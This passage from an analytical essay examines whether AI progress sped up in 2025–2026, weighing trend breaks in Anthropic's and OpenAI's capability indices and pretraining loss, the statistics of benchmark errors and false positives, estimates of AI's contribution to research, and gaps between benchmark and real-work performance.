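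The ratio of 1.63 comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. One chart followed the largest family of Claude models at each date, first Opus and then Mythos, and allowed a jump between them. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. Another chart started the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, and gave a ratio of 1.69.

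dprkay accepts METR's case against a jump alone, so the live disagreement is between a slope that nearly doubled and a jump followed by a smaller change in slope. The published chart has too few models, with error bars too wide, to settle it. dprkay even allows that the whole pattern could be noise, and that the true scores might follow a single straight line or a smooth exponential curve.

The choice affects forecasts because, with a jump included, a year of progress at the new rate equals about 1.6 or 1.7 years at the old rate instead of 1.9. The jump would be real progress, but there would be no reason to expect another one every year.

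In a further refit without the Mythos models, the recent Opus models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos models. These trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that Opus was partly catching up by training on the outputs of Mythos, a technique called distillation. If so, some of the recent growth in Opus scores would be temporary.

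### One break for the industry or one for each developer

So far the question has been about Anthropic. Whether AI as a whole sped up again depends on how the developers' histories fit together, and here it helps to split the state of AI into two parts:

C_m = f_t + g_dt + u_m

C_m is the capability of model m, which developer d released at time t. The common factor, f_t, is the same for all developers. The group-specific factor, g_dt, is how far developer d is ahead of or behind the common factor, and u_m is what is specific to model m. An increase in the slope of f_t speeds up every developer on the same date, whereas a change in one developer's g_dt affects only that developer.

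The blogger nostalgebraist replied to METR's assessment with an argument of the second kind in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In the ordinary ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement also about doubled in late 2025, and this break is visible without the AECI or any unreleased models. Each company led the field after its own speed-up, so the industry's record reflected OpenAI's history first and then Anthropic's.

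In a hypothetical example of how this affects the record, developer A's growth doubles from 8 to 16 points a year after year 1, and developer B's doubles from 10 to 20 points a year after year 3.

| Year | A | B | Best score | Rise in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 104 | 104 | |
| 1 | 108 | 114 | 114 | 10 |
| 2 | 124 | 124 | 124 | 10 |
| 3 | 140 | 134 | 140 | 16 |
| 4 | 156 | 154 | 156 | 16 |
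| 5 | 172 | 174 | 174 | 18 |
| 6 | 188 | 194 | 194 | 20 |

Each developer doubled its pace once, and the best score's growth also only doubled overall, rather than quadrupling. B's doubling raised that growth by just a quarter, from 16 to 20. An analyst might therefore miss B's break by looking only at the best scores, or conclude from B's scores alone that AI progress had doubled again.

Catching up could also explain part of METR's drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Suppose that in October 2025 Anthropic's best model scored 150 and a competitor's scored 155, and that a year later Anthropic led with 178. Anthropic's best score would have risen by 28 points, but the industry's by only 23. If both had been growing by 15 points a year before that, the ratios of new to old growth would be 1.9 and 1.5. The public index is also consistent with this explanation. When Epoch AI updated its estimate in September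 2026, it still described the frontier as having advanced linearly since September 2024.

The evidence that Anthropic did not speed up in 2024 is limited. Its trend up to Opus 4.6 rested on only eight record-setting models, and nostalgebraist calls the data sparse and noisy. With so few models, a moderate change in 2024 could easily go unnoticed or seem to come later than it did.

nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. Dynamic factor models can represent this by letting some series respond to the common factor with a delay. A test that allows only break dates shared by all series would then find two separate breaks, even though a single change in training methods caused both. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its models'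 scores began to rise faster, so this explanation depends on how much reinforcement learning the company did, not just on when it started.

Data on a third developer would help decide between the readings. If Google DeepMind's models have kept their old pace since late 2025, that would count against a break shared by all developers. If they sped up at about the same time as Anthropic's, the change would look less like one company catching up.

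### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, this would mean that without AI's help it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

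METR reasoned partly by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which rules out the most obvious alternative to AI's own contribution. Other possible causes remain, including new methods devised by people, more researchers and better data, and much of the evidence that might separate these from AI's contribution is redacted. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Mowshowitz adds that its team had not expected a large acceleration. Both points make METR's judgment more credible, but they don't replace the redacted evidence.

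Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing on his own behalf, tried to estimate AI's contribution from public data on Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is worth as much as before, Kwa argues, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's total output. In one such model, where coding has weight a in research output, eight times as much code multiplies that output by 8^a, which is 2 when a is one-third. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The weakest assumption is probably that a line of code written by an AI agent is worth as much as one written by a person in 2023.

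AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated in an informal poll that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would require staff to be about 40 times as productive. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

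The disagreement is about the value of one exponent, ε, where multiplying researchers' output by u speeds up progress by a factor of u^ε. Anthropic's statement that a 40-fold uplift in output would double the pace of progress implies an ε of 0.19, so a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Greenblatt's estimate implies an ε of 0.40. Nobody has measured ε well, and with Anthropic's value, even Kwa's argument would leave most of the acceleration unexplained.

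Timing is also a difficulty, because an AI model has to be in use for some time before the research it speeds up can produce a better model. dprkay points out that AI-accelerated research can therefore explain a steeper slope from late 2025 only if Opus 4.5, not Mythos, started the acceleration. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so its figure of 80% applies to the pace in autumn 2026 rather than to the initial acceleration.

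nostalgebraist's objection is about precedent. OpenAI had a speed-up of similar size in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. This doesn't show that agents weren't responsible the second time, but it does show that a doubling can happen without them. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as one of the biggest factors, and that another favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

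The exact ratio matters to Anthropic because its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration". In August 2026, as Brinsa recounts, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The AECI trend can't show whether the ratio is above or below 2, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

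### A break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, a different kind of measurement suggested a much larger break, this time at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

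OpenAI published the loss of 13 models that it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This series avoids one of the main problems with the ECI because the test never changed, so no one had to link old benchmarks to new ones. Loss also has no ceiling in the way that a percentage score does. But this is a single series, measured on one company's code, and 13 models are too few to estimate two slopes and a break date very precisely. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of about four to ten times, depending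 on how METR fitted the trend.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a matching break in early 2026. METR found this puzzling because a model that predicts text better should usually be more capable.

Loss leaves out a large part of what makes current models capable, so the puzzle is smaller than it looks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in the ECI with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of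 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

According to Techkoll, METR offered a possible explanation in a short research note on December 5. Models differ not only in pretraining loss but also in how well they use output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that uses them better can score higher on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much they relied on each of these strengths, and both the ECI and the MCI let models write as much as they need. METR's researchers present this as a hypothesis, and their research notes get less review than their full reports.

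The indices depend on two factors, pretraining and the use of output tokens, while loss depends only on pretraining. Suppose that 1 of the ECI's 14 points of yearly growth came from better pretraining and 13 from better use of output tokens. If pretraining then improves seven times as fast, it contributes 7 points a year. The index keeps growing at 14 points a year only if the contribution from output tokens falls to 7 at the same time, which would be unlikely.

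A simpler possibility is that the index did speed up, but there isn't enough data yet to detect it. If the contribution from output tokens stayed at 13, total growth would rise from 14 points a year to 20. With five record-setting models spread evenly over nine months, and scores that scatter around the trend by 3 points, the standard error of the new slope is about 5 points a year, so a rise of 6 would be barely more than one standard error. The absence of a break in the ECI is therefore evidence against a very large acceleration in overall capability, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

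None of this explains why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that METR left out the most ordinary explanation, which is that after struggling for about two years to scale up pretraining, OpenAI fixed the problems, applied the methods its researchers had developed in the meantime, and then used computing power it already had for several larger training runs. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a new model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take perhaps three or four months, so there was time for more than one step. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat.

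Comparison with Anthropic gives gw's account some support. As Techkoll reports, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A slower earlier decline makes the same recent progress look like a larger speed-up. If OpenAI's loss had earlier been falling by 0.05 a year instead of 0.022, its speed-up would be threefold, not sevenfold. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their rates can't be compared directly.

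A backlog of delayed improvements released over several training runs would cause a level shift spread over some months, which would look like a change of slope for a while. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog. If AI is now speeding up pretraining research itself, the faster fall should continue in models that don't use the backlog.

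## Is a break in the shared factor more credible than a jump on one benchmark?

The mismatch between OpenAI's pretraining loss and the indices followed another in the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in coding but, by one estimate, scored close to the existing trend on the ECI. Gary Marcus cited that estimate in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* as a reason to discount the jump, because the ECI is a broader measure. Breadth protects an index against only some kinds of error.

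### Independent errors

Suppose growth speeds up by one unit on each of 38 benchmarks, the number Ho and colleagues used. An analyst estimates the change on each benchmark separately, with an error variance of σ² = 1. If the errors are independent, the average of N estimates has a variance of σ²/N, so averaging all 38 reduces the standard error from 1 to 0.16. The speed-up is only one standard error on any single benchmark, too small to tell from noise, but about six on the average.

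The index also needs only one test. If nothing has changed and the analyst tests 38 independent benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁸ = 86%

If benchmark errors were independent, testing each of the 59 benchmarks in the current ECI at the 5% level would give a 95% chance of at least one false positive. Real benchmarks share some of their errors, which lowers that chance, but a jump on whichever benchmark attracts attention is still poor evidence of a real change. With 38 benchmarks, the analyst can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 38, which raises the threshold from 2.0 standard errors to 3.2. A test that would have detected a real change on one benchmark 80% of the time then detects it only about a third of the time.

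An index also dilutes the effect of training aimed at one benchmark. If a developer inflates one score by 20 points, a plain average of 38 scores rises by about half a point. The ECI dilutes such inflation less because a model's score depends mostly on the benchmarks near its own level. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model needs results on only four benchmarks to get a score. If a new model's score depends on four equally informative benchmarks and one implies a capability 20 points too high, the score is 5 points too high. Tests for a recent break depend on new models, which often have few results.

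Ho and colleagues tested whether combining benchmarks helps. They related capability scores to METR time horizons using about 60% of the models with known horizons, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a science test, on its own. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Six of them did better than the combined score, but each of those covered at most 13 models. This is decent evidence that an index is a better guide to a model's capability than a typical benchmark. It is weaker evidence about changes in growth, because capability scores and time horizons both rise over time and would be correlated even if their breaks came at different dates.

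### Errors that all benchmarks share

If part of the error is common to every benchmark, averaging removes only the rest:

variance of the average = shared variance + independent variance / N

If benchmark errors have a shared variance of 0.1 and an independent variance of 1, the average of 38 benchmarks has an error variance of 0.1 + 0.026, or about 0.13. Its standard error is 0.36. Without shared error, it would be 0.16, and an average of only about eight benchmarks would match the precision of these 38. Adding more benchmarks cannot bring the variance below 0.1.

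An analyst who overlooks the shared part of the errors and treats them as independent will also find too many breaks. The analyst calculates a standard error of 0.16 and reports a break whenever the average is more than two standard errors, or 0.32, from zero. Because the true standard error is 0.36, this happens 37% of the time when nothing has changed, instead of the expected 5%.

Better agent software, more thinking time and benchmark drift could all produce shared errors. New benchmarks could too if they tilt the index towards the latest models' strengths, because every estimate that uses the new index would include the shift. Lewis suspects this happened in 2024.

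Different indices can also share errors, and even data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd noticed that Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend on the ECI, with an estimated score of about 161, although Anthropic's own index showed about six months of progress in two months. He asked which index to trust. But Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for the model, and a reader of his post explained that the estimate of 161 was converted from Anthropic's own figures. So both charts used the same measurement of Mythos Preview but compared it with different models. Anthropic's chart included only earlier Claude models, which had been behind the industry's best, while the other added models from OpenAI and Google.

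Marcus's "broader measure" was therefore not separate evidence about the model. It suggested that Mythos Preview had not pulled far ahead of the industry's trend, but it couldn't show whether Anthropic had sped up. The conversion may also have been too generous. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes its models more for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch uses.

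### Speed-ups in one subject

Dilution protects an index against a leaked benchmark, but it also hides real changes in a single subject. If growth doubles on 10 of 38 equally weighted benchmarks and stays the same on the others, the average grows 26% faster (10/38). With the ECI growing at 14 points a year, that would mean an increase to 17.7 points a year, which would be hard to detect with a handful of record-setting models.

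The table compares three ways of looking for a one-unit speed-up on the affected benchmarks. Each entry is the expected change divided by its standard error, first with independent errors of variance 1 and then with a shared variance of 0.1 added. A change usually needs a ratio of about 2 to be significant.

| What speeds up | One affected benchmark | Average of the ten benchmarks in its subject | Average of all 38 |
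|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 benchmarks | 1.0 / 1.0 | 3.2 / 2.2 | 6.2 / 2.8 |
| The ten in one subject | 1.0 / 1.0 | 3.2 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 0.7 |
| One benchmark only | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

For a speed-up in one subject, the average for that subject works best. With independent errors, the full index does better than a single affected benchmark if the speed-up covers at least 7 of the 38 benchmarks. With the shared error, the speed-up has to cover at least 13, because averaging leaves all of that error in the index but only a fraction of the speed-up.

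The analyst has to choose the subject before testing, because testing five subjects at the 5% level and reporting the most striking result gives a 23% chance of a false alarm if the tests are independent. The analyst can't use Epoch's mathematics and software scores for this test, because Epoch scales them to the same level as the general index. The analyst would need to fit a separate index to each subject's benchmarks or average a fixed set of them.

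An index can also exaggerate a change if too many of its benchmarks test one subject. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Suppose that 30 of 38 benchmarks test mathematics and coding, and growth doubles only on those. The index then grows 79% faster, but for someone whose work is one-fifth mathematics and coding, growth weighted by their work is only 20% faster. The index would be right about its benchmarks, but "AI progress has nearly doubled" would be a bad summary for that person. This could happen even within coding, since WeirdML shows no speed-up.

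### How much a reported break should change a belief

The effect of a reported break on the odds that it is real depends on the test's power and false-positive rate:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (power / false-positive rate)

Suppose someone gives a real speed-up a 20% chance before seeing the result, or odds of 1 to 4. Ho and colleagues' rule had an average false-positive rate of 38% in simulations. If we assume its power is 90%, a reported break multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.38, or 2.4. The odds become 0.59 to 1, a probability of 37%. With the same power and a false-positive rate of 5%, a reported break would multiply the odds by 18 and raise the probability to 82%.

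The table adds some other cases, all starting from 20%.

| Reported result | Power | False-positive rate | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index break, rule with many false positives | 90% | 38% | 2.4 | 37% |
| Index break, strict test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| Index break, strict test, but the benchmarks may have changed | 92% | 24% | 3.8 | 49% |
| Jump on one benchmark chosen in advance | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
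| Jump on at least one of 38 benchmarks | nearly 100% | 86% | 1.2 | 23% |

The third row assumes a 20% chance that a change in the benchmarks or test conditions would produce a break by itself. This removes most of the benefit of the stricter test, so checking for such changes may be worth more than refining the statistics. The bottom two rows show how much it matters whether the benchmark was chosen before or after seeing the results. A jump on a benchmark chosen in advance is better evidence than an index break from a rule with many false positives, even if the single-benchmark test has much lower power. A report that some benchmark has jumped, with no benchmark named in advance, is almost uninformative.

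The rule with many false positives is better at ruling out a speed-up than at confirming one. If it detects no break, the probability of a speed-up falls from 20% to 4%, provided its power really is 90%. But the 4% figure shouldn't be applied mechanically to 2024, because the estimated ratio fell just short of the rule's threshold, and a near-doubling isn't strong evidence of no change.

Agreement between two series strengthens the evidence for a break only if their errors differ. Epoch AI describes the 2024 speed-ups in the ECI and METR's time horizon as consistent with each other. If each had come from an independent test with a 38% false-positive rate and 90% power, the two together would raise the probability of a real speed-up from 20% to 58%. If the same flaw caused both, as Lewis suspects, the probability would be 37%, the same as from one test alone. The correct figure is probably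 between the two, because the series overlap only partly.

### When to trust the index and when to trust one series

A break in the index is better evidence than a jump on one benchmark when it appears in several subjects, including on benchmarks that developers don't advertise. It should also hold up when the analyst leaves out each subject in turn and checks for drift. The newest models need results on many benchmarks they have not nearly saturated, because an index with 59 benchmarks gives little protection if only four can still distinguish the latest models.

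A single series can be better if its questions and test conditions have stayed the same, developers have had no chance to train on it, and it has many questions and room for higher scores. It also needs a long enough record from before the suspected break. Above all, it should measure what the analyst wants to know. Todd wanted to know whether AI was starting to speed up AI research, so he preferred METR's time horizon, which concentrates on software and research tasks, to any other single benchmark. Pretraining loss has some of these advantages, but it does not reflect the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which shows that a clean series can miss much of what people mean by capability.

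Todd's favorite measure is revenue, because companies have little reason to pay for AI that only does well on tests. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the early months of 2026. This apparent acceleration could come from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. A total grows faster as its faster-growing part becomes a larger share of it, so even a series that is hard to game can show a misleading break. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth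 rate has changed.

A break is also more believable if separate evidence points to a cause of the right size. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the doubling in Anthropic's index is a real doubling of progress and estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to produce it. Growth in training compute, which also drives progress, has not sped up, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, labor would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times.

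The match is encouraging, but self-reports like these have tended to be too high. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt put the true uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 times, while staff estimated four. If the 12-fold figure is too high in the same proportion, the real uplift is 4.8 times, which is within Cotra's initial range of four to nine but well below ten. Her calculation shows that a doubling is plausible, but the assumptions and the survey are too uncertain to confirm the ratio in the index.

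### Do index gains match real work?

Even a perfectly measured break in an index might matter little outside the tests. Lewis distinguishes two inferences. The first goes from a test score to the ability the test measures, and the second goes from that ability to the one people care about. Drift checks and break tests address the first inference, but several critics doubt the second.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed criticism. Naam converted ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared them with data on how AI performs in research work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model as of September 1, 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.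 Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The same-model comparison is fairer, because the larger ratios may compare one company's best model with another company's data.

Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A test that a computer can mark must consist of well-defined tasks, and much real work is messier. In January, METR (2026) noted that all the tasks in one of its collections are self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration. None of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person. Lorica adds that much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration also comes from tasks with clear answers.

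Performance also varies too much within real research work for one index number to represent it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on OpenAI data in which agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

The best reply to Naam is that if the horizon in real work is always one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, the two grow at the same rate and any break falls on the same date. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points, so at 14 points a year, real work would be about 1.8 years behind the benchmarks. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses a time horizon to predict when AI can do a particular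 job, but it wouldn't weaken the evidence for an acceleration if the ratio stayed constant.

The ratio is also very sensitive to the required success rate. One objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If no one could do 15% of the tasks given to agents at a company, perhaps because a file is missing, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. On METR's S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon by another factor of 14, to about four minutes. At 50% success, the same impossible tasks would only halve the horizon, from 14 hours to 7. A modest share of impossible tasks could account for much of a 33-fold gap at 80%. Naam could fairly answer that badly specified tasks are part of real work, but then the gap would be due as much to the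 work as to the AI.

Naam's other claim is more relevant to a break. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continued, gains on the index would translate into less and less progress at work. But this record covers only four months at one company, and another OpenAI figure suggests the opposite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so either trend could partly reflect a change in the mix of tasks.

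Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, as well as on easily scored tests. Zhu found that benchmarks of economically useful work correlated with academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. That makes it less likely that the general factor is only skill at exams, although the work benchmarks are still tests and Zhu compared models at one point in time, not how they improved.

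Even if AI improves at real tasks, the work as a whole may not speed up. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They ship software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will do the parts of a job that are too hard to specify as a task. OpenAI partly agrees, saying in an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that agents are succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks but that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures.

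The data that Naam and OpenAI compare cover only a few months of 2026, so they can't show whether real work sped up along with the index in 2024 or late 2025. To test that, a company would need records of similar tasks from before and after the suspected break, judged by the same standard of success. It could also give old and new models the same sample of past assignments, including the messy ones.
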